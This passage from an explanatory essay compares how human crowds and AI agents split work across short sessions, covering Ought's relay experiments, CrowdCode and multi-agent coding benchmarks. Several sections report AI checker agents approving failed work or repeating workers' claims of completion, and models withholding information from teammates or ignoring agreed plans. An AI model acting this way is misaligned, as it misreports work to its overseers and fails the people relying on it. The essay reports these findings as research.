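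One part of CrowdCode's design bears directly on debugging, which one relay player had given as an example of work that was hard to split off. A worker whose function fails a test can look at the result of every other function it calls. Suppose a function that adds numbers receives −1 and 2 and returns −1. The worker changes the result to 1 and runs the test again. If the test now passes, the fault is probably in the adding function, and the software sends the correction to another worker as a new test for that function. Each person has to understand only one function, and the search moves through the program until someone finds the mistake.

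This works only if a worker knows what the right result is. The 41 players on *Step Numbers* had no smaller case with a known answer, so they would first have had to work one out. The tool was also fragile at first. In 2014, some participants couldn't do their debugging microtasks because faulty code written by others prevented the tests from running.

### Where the crowd's hours went

None of the three crowds finished its program. After the 2018 sessions, LaToza and colleagues repaired the code until it passed tests that the workers had never seen. The crowd of six had come very close to finishing, and the researchers changed seven lines of its code and added six. For the crowd of eight, which had left a substantial amount undone, they changed 33 lines and added 69, about a quarter of what that crowd had written.

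The larger crowd submitted fewer microtasks than the smaller one (468 against 540), even though it had 40 person-hours rather than 30. Only about 19 of its 40 hours went into submitted work, compared with almost 25 of 30 in the smaller crowd. The rest went on tutorials, surveys, skipped microtasks, and waiting for the software to assign a microtask. There was only one crowd of each size, so nobody can tell whether the two extra people caused the difference or whether, for example, the larger crowd was less skilled.

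Even the 44 hours of submitted work went mostly on other things than writing the program:

| Kind of work | Share of submitted working time |
|---|---:|
| Reviewing other people's work | 37% |
| Turning planned tests into code | 22% |
| Writing and editing functions | 17% |
| Everything else, including planning tests and debugging | 24% |

In about a third of reviews, the reviewer sent the work back for someone else to redo. The crowds wrote 2,920 lines of tests for 490 lines of program, and some of the tests were redundant. LaToza and colleagues attributed this to how they had split the work. The person who planned the tests for a function earned a good review by being thorough, but other people had to write them. Someone doing both jobs would have planned fewer tests to avoid the extra work.

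Participants also needed time to learn. They took an average of 14.5 minutes to submit their first microtask, so someone working a single ten-minute session would typically have submitted nothing. Reviewers sent back 78 percent of these first attempts. Whenever people met a new kind of microtask, the median time rose from about 1.5 minutes to 5.5, and the median review score fell from 5 to 3. Scores improved during the sessions and then leveled off, which supports Ought's suspicion that its relay players had too little practice.

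Workers also misunderstood tasks because they lacked context. One person wrote a function and another wrote its tests from the same description, and they sometimes understood it differently. In the drawing program, one planned test was based on the mistaken idea that a new rectangle depended on the previous element, which mattered only for freehand lines. The person assigned to write the test noticed and reported the problem. Participants in 2018 reported 63 problems, most of them about tests that were vague or hard to understand. Other misreadings emerged only when a test failed.

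Letting workers object made a large difference. In the 2014 version, workers sometimes described a function using the wrong data type, for example plain text where the client had defined a special type. The people writing the tests could see the mistake but had no way to report it. They had to use the wrong type in their tests, so one careless entry led to more incorrect work.

One programmer in the 2014 study liked seeing so little because there was less to keep in mind, while others found the missing information a burden. Eleven of the 12 participants said that a system like CrowdCode would make them more likely to contribute to an open source project. They were paid to take part and gave this opinion after one session, so it is weak evidence that they would contribute.

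LaToza and colleagues did not have anyone write the same programs alone, so it is unknown how much splitting the work slowed it down. They guessed in 2014 that output per hour was lower than in ordinary programming, and in 2018 they cited their own figures as a sign of the overhead. The crowds wrote about 34 lines of code per person-hour in the first study and 11 in the second, counting only submitted work. These numbers are hard to compare because the tasks differed and the second study added reviews. The researchers' goal was to make use of people who have ten minutes to spare and would otherwise contribute nothing, not to be efficient.

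### When the plan has to change

In the simplest crowd workflows, a researcher writes down every step before anyone starts. LaToza and colleagues argued in 2014 that this can't work for programming, because nobody knows in advance which functions and tests a program will need. A programmer discovers halfway through writing one function that another is missing. An earlier system, CrowdForge, let workers divide a problem into parts, which others solved and merged, but the person requesting the work still fixed the order of these steps. CrowdCode instead creates new microtasks in response to what workers write.

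"Flash organizations" gave workers even more freedom. Bernstein (2017) described three, in which outside leaders hired strangers online to pursue goals that crowd work had been unable to achieve. A medical resident wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to send patient information ahead to the hospital. The other two leaders wanted a storytelling card game and a website for planning workshops. Members could change the organization itself much as programmers change shared code, by editing a copy and merging it into the original.

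The three organizations completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours of work, over 35 to 46 days. They produced two mobile apps, three web applications and two illustrated card decks. These projects were far more ambitious than anything in the other studies, but they are weak evidence about short sessions, because the average task took about five hours, long enough to get to know a project, and each organization had a leader who knew what it was for. No second group tried the same projects with a fixed plan, so it's unclear how much the freedom to change the plan contributed.

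### Who does the splitting

Unlike most crowd workers, Ought's participants had to work out how to divide the problem. They had to do this in the same short turns or narrow workspaces as the rest of their work.

| Project | What was settled in advance | What was left to the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts, sorting and transcription | Every step | Carrying out the steps |
| Knowledge Accelerator | The stages and how results passed between them | Finding, grouping and writing up information |
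| CrowdCode | The first functions, the types of data and the kinds of microtask | Code, tests and any further functions |
| Ought's relay | Ten-minute turns | The approach, the division of work and the notes |
| Ought's question trees | The main question and limits on time or text | Every subquestion |

The crowd workers in the first three rows completed most of their pieces, while Ought's participants often got stuck. This suggests that strangers can do short pieces of work quite well and that dividing the work into the right pieces is the hard part. CrowdCode's designers seem to have thought so too. They had the client define the data types, because that requires a view of the whole program, which no worker had. In 2018 they also left software architecture and design out of the experiment.

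But the projects further up the table also had easier tasks. Researchers who study split work naturally choose tasks they know how to split, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to use. Perhaps nobody could have written a plan that let strangers solve *Step Numbers* in ten-minute turns, even with unlimited time. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group an expert's plan and have another group invent its own for the same problem.

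Research on workflows that crowds create for themselves comes closest to such a comparison. According to the summary in *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes from 1Cademy, crowds completed their tasks successfully when the requester could edit the plan as it developed. Without that help, workers had to plan with a limited understanding of what the requester wanted. Their difficulty was partly a lack of context, which better planning skills wouldn't have fixed.

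Having an expert do the planning has its own drawbacks. In Collabode, a system that came before CrowdCode, one programmer described each small job and checked the results. LaToza and colleagues concluded from that work that managing short jobs done by people who come and go takes longer than doing the jobs yourself. The programmer also struggled to spot subtle bugs in the code that others returned.

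Planning takes much less time per task if people can reuse the plan. The procedure for adding up a receipt works for any receipt, and the Knowledge Accelerator used one set of stages for 11 questions. Designers of systems that chain language models together have borrowed from this work, and *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to show which arrangements of steps suit which goals. But a research question may come up only once, and then all the planning time goes into one answer. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor LaToza and colleagues included design time in their figures. If they had, the split versions would have looked slower, especially for a task that nobody will repeat.

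## AI agents working with short or separate contexts

Ought had talked about running more experiments after the one on movie reviews. Wei Dai found no sign of them and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. Ought doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it ended its experiments with people. The inconclusive results or the rapid improvement of language models may have played a part, but both explanations are guesses.

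Ought turned to forecasting tools, including Ergo, a software library that combined people's judgments with models, and then to Elicit, its AI research assistant. It explained that it moved on from forecasting because, for many forecasts, people lacked good research and reasoning rather than forecasting software.

Elicit also split questions but gave the pieces to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer developed the splits. The programmer might start with two steps, finding the part of a medical paper that mentions a placebo and then asking what the placebo was. The programmer ran these steps on papers with known answers, found the step that had failed, split or rewrote it, and tried again. On papers set aside for testing, the improved program described placebos correctly 65 percent of the time, against 25 percent for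 a simpler one. Accuracy also rose from 53 to 70 percent on whether participants had stuck to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent on questions about language-processing papers.

Much of the gain came from helping the models of the time handle long documents. The programmer, who could see the whole task and the right answers, also did the job that Ought's participants struggled with most.

### The same worker with and without the context

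Ought couldn't easily compare a participant's work on part of a problem with the same person's work on the whole. Someone who has read a passage can't forget it, and someone who has solved a Project Euler problem alone can't fairly be tested on it again as a relay player. A language model starts each run with only the text it receives and what it learned in training. Researchers can therefore give the same model the whole problem in one run and a fragment in another, keeping its skill and instructions the same. This is close to Ought's thought experiment about copies of yourself.

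In an early attempt, the AI research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a model from 2020, evaluate expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. On the simplest problems, GPT-3 was right 66 percent of the time when it wrote out the steps and 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17 and 2 percent. These runs kept all the steps in one context. In another test, the researchers split a branching calculation across separate calls to the model, and accuracy was 22 percent, compared with 3 percent for direct answers. At the greatest depth, accuracy was below 1 percent with either method, because one wrong piece was enough to make the result wrong.

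Splitting didn't help with multiple-choice word problems, where GPT-3 stayed within three points of the 20 percent it would have got by guessing. EleutherAI suspected that these problems still required a conceptual leap before any calculation could begin.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of context. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model could split this into one question about each band and then compare the answers.

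In one version, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. In another, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question. The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning was "faithful", meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

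| How the model answered | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | Loss of accuracy from misleading cues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directly, after seeing examples | 79.7% | – | 10.5 points |
| Step by step | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Asking subquestions barely reduced accuracy as long as the model could see everything. Separating the contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, leaving only a third of the improvement that step-by-step reasoning had brought over direct answers. On elementary science, one of the four question sets, the model did worse with separate contexts than when it answered directly (85.7 versus 88.0 percent).

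But the missing context also protected the model. A subquestion about how many members Guster has doesn't repeat the user's wrong suggestion, so the suggestion can't influence the reply. In contrast, missing context made Ought's judges easier to mislead, because a malicious expert could choose which quotes they saw.

The model often failed to write subquestions that made sense on their own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues corrected for this by adding examples to the prompt, and the model followed them in every later run. Ought had no comparable way to make a correction last, because its group of volunteers kept changing.

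### A million moves, one at a time

The most extreme case of splitting so far involves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves (2<sup>20</sup> − 1). In earlier tests, leading models writing out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

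In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, make one move per call. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. Calls voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

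If a single call is right with probability *p*, the lead needed to win is *k* votes, and all wrong calls agree with each other, the chance of getting through *s* moves without an error is

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>−*s*</sup>.

Suppose each call errs one time in 1,000, which is roughly what the researchers found for short answers. With a lead of one vote, the chance of completing a million moves is practically zero. A lead of two raises the chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. That takes just three calls per move, and the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

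Voting relies on errors being independent, as does Ought's plan to use several judges. Errors on most moves seem to have been independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 positions, the model did not get any position wrong in both. But a few positions were much harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model was more likely to be wrong when it had rambled.

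The puzzle is almost perfectly suited to this method. Even after half a million moves, the next worker needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move to know where things stand. The prompt supplied the strategy, although models often propose it themselves, so Meyerson and colleagues described their result as a test of execution rather than insight. They had some early success on multiplication problems with agents that split the work themselves, but left open whether some important tasks can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to work out how to divide.

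### Software passed from session to session

Writing a large program is closer to Ought's relay. An AI agent, a model that works in a loop using tools such as a code editor, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, a new session may have to take over. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before.

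Anthropic had one agent turn the specification into a list of tasks. Coding agents then worked through the list one feature at a time, leaving files for the next agent. A software practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said this approach relied on written feature lists, compulsory tests, small saved steps and a script that started every session with a working app. The next agent still has to read the notes, but the script and tests show whether the program runs, which spares the agent some of the checking that used up relay players' turns.

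By April 2026, Anthropic had published a later version with three agents, one each for planning, building and checking. The engineer who designed this team compared it with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both and giving them the same short request for a program to make video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The team's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer ran each setup only once and judged the results personally, so the difference in cost is more reliable evidence than the difference in quality.

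The work also showed how quickly the right amount of splitting can change. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish prematurely as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, so Anthropic cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handover file. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the same agent continue while software summarized the earlier work. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped splitting the work into one feature at a time. The builder agent then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

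Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets to show that assumptions about a model can become outdated. But a separate planner remained useful, because without one the builder started before working out what to build and produced a program with fewer features. The checker helped mainly on parts the builder couldn't yet do reliably alone.

Long projects can still take many sessions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 agents that worked on the same code. In nearly 2,000 sessions, and for $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. The agents averaged about 50 lines of finished code and $10 per session.

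None of the human groups in Ought's or LaToza's studies built anything on this scale. But a compiler is unusually easy to check, since a correctly translated program has to run and give the right results. The project also didn't have a single agent do the same job for comparison, so it can't show how much splitting the work hurt performance.

### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. In others, they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The tools and instructions stayed the same, and each team shared the same total number of steps that a single agent had.

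| Task | Average score of a single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the best financial teams went from 35 to 63 percent. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked at everything.

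Crafting has no such parts. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team split the work among three agents, with one handling the recipe, one the inventory and one the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The other two used up steps and produced messages that an agent had to read.

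Kim and colleagues found that coordination added 58 percent more work for agents that never talked to each other and 515 percent more for teams with both a coordinator and conversation between members. They also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because one kind of team slightly improved on the 63 percent that single agents scored on office tasks, while teams brought almost no benefit on command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34 percent. Their statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in scores, though it identified the best structure for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back.

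They also report that teams whose members worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### Two programmers, each with half the request

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a coding job between two agents roughly halved the best models' success rate, compared with giving the whole job to one agent. Each of the 652 tasks was to add two features to the same piece of software. Each agent in a pair was given one feature and worked on a separate copy of the code, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the copies and ran the tests for both features.

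Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, around half the rate of one agent. The average drop across the five models was 30 percent. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline was inevitable if each additional agent added another feature to the task, as the main design suggests. But if agents had got each feature right independently at the two-agent rate, success would have fallen only to 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four.

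Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced clashes between edits but didn't significantly improve success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 percent of pairs had clashing edits, compared with 51 percent otherwise. Agents that named exact files and lines also did better. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. One pair agreed on the line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use.

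Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. The most common, at 42 percent, was that one agent had clearly described its plans and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Broken promises accounted for 32 percent, and failures to share information or answer questions for 26 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and its partner replying that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

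*CooperBench* contrasts this with human teams, which it says usually benefit from extra members, but the researchers didn't test any human teams. The paper probably overstates the contrast, since LaToza's crowd of eight programmers got less done than his crowd of six. His programmers also had software that gave them separate functions to work on.

Agents may also benefit from dividing the work before any of them starts, as *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes. Agents that run at the same time get parts of the code that don't overlap, and any change that others depend on is merged before their work. The paper argues that because agents work in seconds, a warning about a clash may come too late to prevent the damage.

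### Results from newer models

*CooperBench* tested models from 2025. Later results suggest that stronger models lose less by working together, but none of these results come from repeating its test.

*CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams on planning tasks for agents that act in a physical environment. The average success rate fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held comparatively steady, while a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, dropped from 16.9 to 7.7 percent. Teams also did better when one decision-maker could see everyone's situation. Letting separate agents talk made up for only part of the difference.

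Yubin Kim, who led the study of 260 combinations, also led *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which set stricter limits on what each agent could see. *TeamBench* divided jobs such as repairing software among a planner, a worker and a checker. The planner read the full requirements but couldn't touch the files. The worker could edit the files but saw only a short brief and whatever the planner passed on. The checker compared the result with the requirements. The operating system enforced these limits, so no agent could do another's job.

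Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 13 models, completed 37.8 percent of tasks as a team and 35.6 percent alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored four points lower. In a more detailed test of Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, teams scored almost 16 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where it had done worst. They scored between 7 and 10 points lower on the three fifths where it had done best.

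This fits the earlier finding that teams help most when a single agent struggles, but chance probably exaggerates the pattern. Tasks on which the single agent was unlucky are more likely to fall into the lowest-scoring group, where almost any second attempt will look better. Lucky runs are more likely to fall into the highest-scoring group, where a second attempt will tend to look worse. Averaged over all 155 tasks, teams scored half a point higher, which could easily be noise.

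The checkers did little good. Removing the checker raised the average score by 5.5 points. In runs that mixed smaller models from three companies, checkers that gave a verdict approved 49 percent of the work that failed an automatic test. Some never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim to have finished. Anthropic's engineer had seen Claude find real faults and then justify approving the work anyway, and had to revise its instructions several times to make it stricter. Ought's movie-review judges had also accepted what they read too readily.

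### What faster reading changes

Models differ from people most in how long they take to catch up. A ten-page document could take up a relay player's whole turn, but a model can read it in seconds. Whoever runs the agents still pays for the reading each time a new session starts, but the reading no longer uses up the time needed for the work. Agents also have less need for short sessions. A volunteer may have only ten minutes to spare, while an agent can usually continue until its context window is full, and then keep going from a summary.

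Identical workers also remove some of Ought's other difficulties. No worker has to wonder whether the previous one could program, and an instruction that works for one copy can be given to all the others at once. But identical workers can make identical mistakes, which voting won't catch. A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that agents will help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes capable models that withheld information from teammates, even though sharing it had no downside for them and they had been told to maximize the group's revenue. A small bonus for sharing helped these models, while others needed explicit procedures.

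Models still lose context when one hands work to another, often even though the information was passed on. In *TeamBench*, the planners' messages contained on average 79 percent of the crucial details in the requirements, such as names and values, but only 24 percent appeared in the workers' commands and their results. The true loss was smaller, since a worker can act on a detail without repeating it. In *CooperBench*, too, many agents ignored plans they had received, a problem that faster reading doesn't solve.

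Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions in which people worked under the same division of roles, the closest thing so far to a direct comparison. People working alone worked directly on the task. Those in human teams spent more of their effort looking for information that someone else had, as Ought's participants did. People who joined a team of agents often just approved what the agents had done.

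## Where time was lost and errors arose

When a group fails to solve a problem in short sessions, the remedy depends on the cause. Better notes won't reduce the time people spend waiting for their turn, and someone who never saw the relevant paragraph won't benefit from a longer turn.

Li, Luther and North (2018) also split up work that seems to require seeing everything at once. In *CrowdIA*, they had crowd workers try to solve mysteries by finding a hidden suspect or target in many scraps of text. Software took the workers through five steps: finding relevant documents, extracting facts, sorting the facts, forming hypotheses and writing up the best one. The crowds solved an easy mystery and a moderate one, and were one step away from solving a difficult one.

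| Case | Limit per worker | What each worker saw | Who designed the split | How answers were checked | Cost and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's relay | 10 minutes | The whole problem, notes and code | Players, as they went | A website accepted or rejected the final number | 48 hours; 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Ought's question trees | Mostly 90 seconds | One question, with pointers to the text | Participants, as they went | Whoever had asked a question judged the reply | About 50 hours; a few questions solved |
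| Ought's judging of answers | 650 characters | One question and two rival answers | Judges, as they went | An opposing expert could contest each answer | In an extreme case, 195 assignments and no verdict |
| Ought's judging of arguments | 400 to 600 characters | One step of an argument | An expert who had read the review | At least four judges scored each step | 1,552 judgments at depth 2; 34 of 49 verdicts right, at a setting chosen afterward |
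| Receipts, in Cheng and colleagues | One item | The item and a running total | Researchers | Researchers compared the total with the right one | 1.3 to 1.8 times as long, with fewer errors |
| Knowledge Accelerator | One small task | Part of the material | Researchers | People rated the finished articles | Better ratings than web pages, except travel sites |
| CrowdCode, 2018 | 10 minutes | One function and descriptions of the data | Researchers began it, workers extended it | Tests and reviews of each piece | 70 hours; two unfinished programs, one nearly complete |
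| CrowdIA | One slice of the material | The slice and a line about the overall goal | Researchers | Software screened each submission | Two of three mysteries solved |
| Towers of Hanoi (AI) | One move | The disks, the last move and a strategy | Researchers | Votes on every move | At least three calls per move; no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
| Chains of notes (AI) | One attempt at a game | The last note and the agent's own attempt | Researchers set the order, agents chose what to pass on | The game displayed marks for progress | Eight attempts in a chain matched 2.5 to 4 by one agent |

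The cost figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The column on checking is more useful. CrowdCode tested each function and the Towers of Hanoi system voted on every move, while relay players learned only whether their final number was right. But a piece can be checked only if somebody knows what it should produce, and that kind of work is also easier to split, so we can't tell from the table how much the checks themselves helped.

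### Catching up

The relay is the clearest case of time lost to catching up. A player commenting under *Solving Math Problems by Relay* described turns spent entirely on reading, but nobody timed the reading.

*Handoff Debt* comes closer to a measurement. The researchers interrupted an AI agent that was repairing software and had another agent take over. When one copy of the model Qwen took over from another and received only the files, the median run contained 99 events (actions and their results). The median was about 54 with the first agent's notes and 41 with its full log. Apparently, more than half of the activity in the files-only runs went into rediscovering what the first agent already knew.

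The share of repairs that succeeded rose much less, from 46 percent to between 51 and 53 percent. For an agent that can keep going, poor notes mainly mean extra work. A person with ten minutes can't do that work, so the same notes are more likely to keep the group from reaching an answer. The full log isn't much use to that person either, because including it brought the second agent's opening instructions to 87,000 characters, about an hour's reading.

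The form of the notes matters as well as their length. In early trials of CrowdIA, workers drew diagrams of how the facts were connected. Later workers had great trouble using these diagrams because they had no obvious starting point and relied on their author's private reasoning. The later workers missed key findings or wrote hypotheses that contradicted the evidence, and they tended to start their own diagrams instead of revising old ones. Workers did improve one another's written conclusions. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the free-form diagrams with a fixed set of tags.

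### Context that doesn't fit in a quote

Ought's movie-review experiment best shows what happens when the necessary context is too spread out to pass on. Another hour to think would not have helped a judge who had been misled by an accurate quote.

A handoff between workers can leave out details that would have fitted in it. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a simulated household task in which one AI agent explores and another moves objects. The explorer needs to pass on only what each object is and where to find it. In a set of office tasks, one agent reads the records and another makes the changes. The second agent needs exact record numbers, times and email addresses, and a summary can easily omit one. A form with a field for each item might fix that, but it wouldn't capture the impression that two paragraphs of a review leave on a reader.

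### Errors that nobody caught

The faulty line in *Step Numbers*, which survived to the last of 41 players, is the best example of an error passed on.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* measured how long mistakes last in notes. Its AI agents played small games with hidden rules. The researchers knew the rules, so they could check every note for accuracy. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the rule disappeared from the notes.

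Only about 6 percent of the rules in later notes were wrong, though. Far more were missing, since the notes correctly stated only half of the games' rules. Agents passed on conclusions fairly reliably but seldom added those their predecessors had missed. A missing rule set the next agent back somewhat in those games, but one wrong line in a program can make every later hour of work useless, and errors in a long argument compound too.

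### Waiting and working at cross-purposes

Ought's two-month tree is the most extreme case of poor scheduling. If each of its 195 assignments took ten minutes, which is a guess, the tree was idle about 98 percent of the time. Slowdown excludes this idle time because it counts only working time, but a volunteer who waits a week for a reply may well have lost interest. In CrowdCode, waiting did use up paid hours.

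CrowdIA's designers found that workers could judge the relevance of documents in parallel, but produced duplicates when they extracted facts that way. Extraction worked better when each worker added to what the previous worker had found.

Participants also need shared norms, which Ought's automatic scheduler couldn't supply.

### Finding the split

Participants in Ought's answer-judging game were trying to win, but they did not find good strategies. This is the best evidence of how hard it is to invent a way of dividing the work.

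A smaller Ought project, which collected estimation questions, suggests that the hard part is thinking of how to split a question. One question was how many cells there are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. Once someone had thought of dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell, two helpers could each look up or estimate one number without knowing about the other. Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to imitate such splits, and its steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. That figure probably understates its ability somewhat, because a question can have several good splits.

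Even a sound plan may need changing once work begins. Li and colleagues first had people follow the five steps alone, and everyone who worked on the difficult mystery had to go back and revise earlier steps. A crowd worker who sees only one slice at one step is unlikely to notice that an earlier step needs revision.

### A model of turns and notes

The simple slowdown formula can be extended to show how catch-up and handover time limit a relay. As before, if *c* minutes of a *T*-minute turn go to catching up and *h* to handing over, *T* − *c* − *h* minutes remain for the problem, and the slowdown is *T*/(*T* − *c* − *h*). The numbers are invented, so the result is only an illustration.

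With *c* = 4 and *h* = 2, the slowdown is 10/4 = 2.5 for a 10-minute turn and 60/54 = 1.11 for a 60-minute turn.

Notes usually get longer, however. Suppose that catching up takes the first player two minutes and each later player half a minute more than the last, while handing over always takes two. The useful minutes in successive ten-minute turns are then

6 + 5.5 + 5 + … + 1 + 0.5 = 39.

The 12th player has half a minute left for the problem and the 13th has none. Adding people can't help, because the 14th would have even more to read. With twenty-minute turns, the sum is

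16 + 15.5 + 15 + … + 1 + 0.5 = 264.

| Turn length | Turns with any useful work | Total time | Useful work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 12 | 2 hours | 39 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 32 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 264 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 52 | 26 hours | 689 minutes |

Doubling the turn from ten minutes to twenty yields almost seven times as much work, because each turn has more useful time and the chain lasts longer. If the first turn has *u* useful minutes and catch-up time grows by *g* minutes per turn, the total useful time is *u*(*u* + *g*)/2*g* minutes. For long chains, this grows roughly with the square of *u*.

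Using a turn to condense the notes can bring the reading time back down. After four ten-minute turns, the group has done 6 + 5.5 + 5 + 4.5 = 21 minutes of work. The fifth player reads for four minutes and spends the other six rewriting the notes, so that the next player again needs only two minutes to catch up. Repeating this gives 21 minutes of work in every 50, a slowdown by a factor of 2.4, and the group can continue indefinitely. It can't delay the rewriting for long, because the 13th player would need eight minutes to read the notes and have only two left to rewrite them, and the 17th would spend the whole turn reading.

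Assuming a complete reset is optimistic, because a group that makes progress has more to explain. If each condensed version takes a minute longer to read than the one before, the group's total working time is again limited, this time to 21 + 17 + 13 + 9 + 5 + 1.5 = 66.5 minutes.

The AI chains also suggest that condensing work well may require going back to the original, which a person can rarely do in six minutes. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most through its notes, agents scored an average of 1.65 out of 5 with ordinary notes. Asking each writer to revise the inherited note raised the score only to 1.98. Letting the writer read the full record of every earlier attempt raised it to 3.47, with notes still limited to 300 characters. It could be worth giving the one person who condenses the work a much longer turn.

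Better notes at every handover can also save time, but only in long chains. If an extra minute of handover halves the growth in catch-up time, the limit for ten-minute turns rises from 39 to 52.5 minutes. But the group is behind for the first eight turns and draws level at the ninth.

### How well the model fits the relay

Ought's games averaged seven turns. In the model with growing notes, seven turns contain 31.5 minutes of useful work, but the ten problems with time estimates would have taken one person about 40 minutes each. A typical game would thus have ended too early even if every player had been competent and made no mistakes. The model's slowdown over seven turns is 2.2, within the range of 1.1 to 2.3 for the problems that players solved.

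The fastest solution doesn't fit the model. Its slowdown of 1.1 leaves less than a minute per turn for catching up and handing over, while the model assumes at least four minutes. The estimated solo time may have been too high, or one player may have been unusually quick. The model also slightly overstates how much relays slow the work, because a person working alone has to read the problem too.

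The two versions of the model give different results for the 41-player game. If catch-up time had stayed at four minutes, the group would have done 164 minutes of useful work, well above the 90 minutes that the hardest problems might take one person. If it had grown by half a minute per turn, the last 29 players would have contributed nothing. The bug could explain the failure in either case. The editing history might show which version fits the game better, since the time before each player's first edit roughly measures catch-up time.

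Human chains can do much better than the growing-notes version predicts. In Tessler and colleagues' *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), 80 people formed ten chains of eight and played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game, then left a message for the next player and earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. The chains improved about as fast as individuals who had unlimited lives. A few rules of a game fit in a short message, so later players had little more to read than earlier ones.

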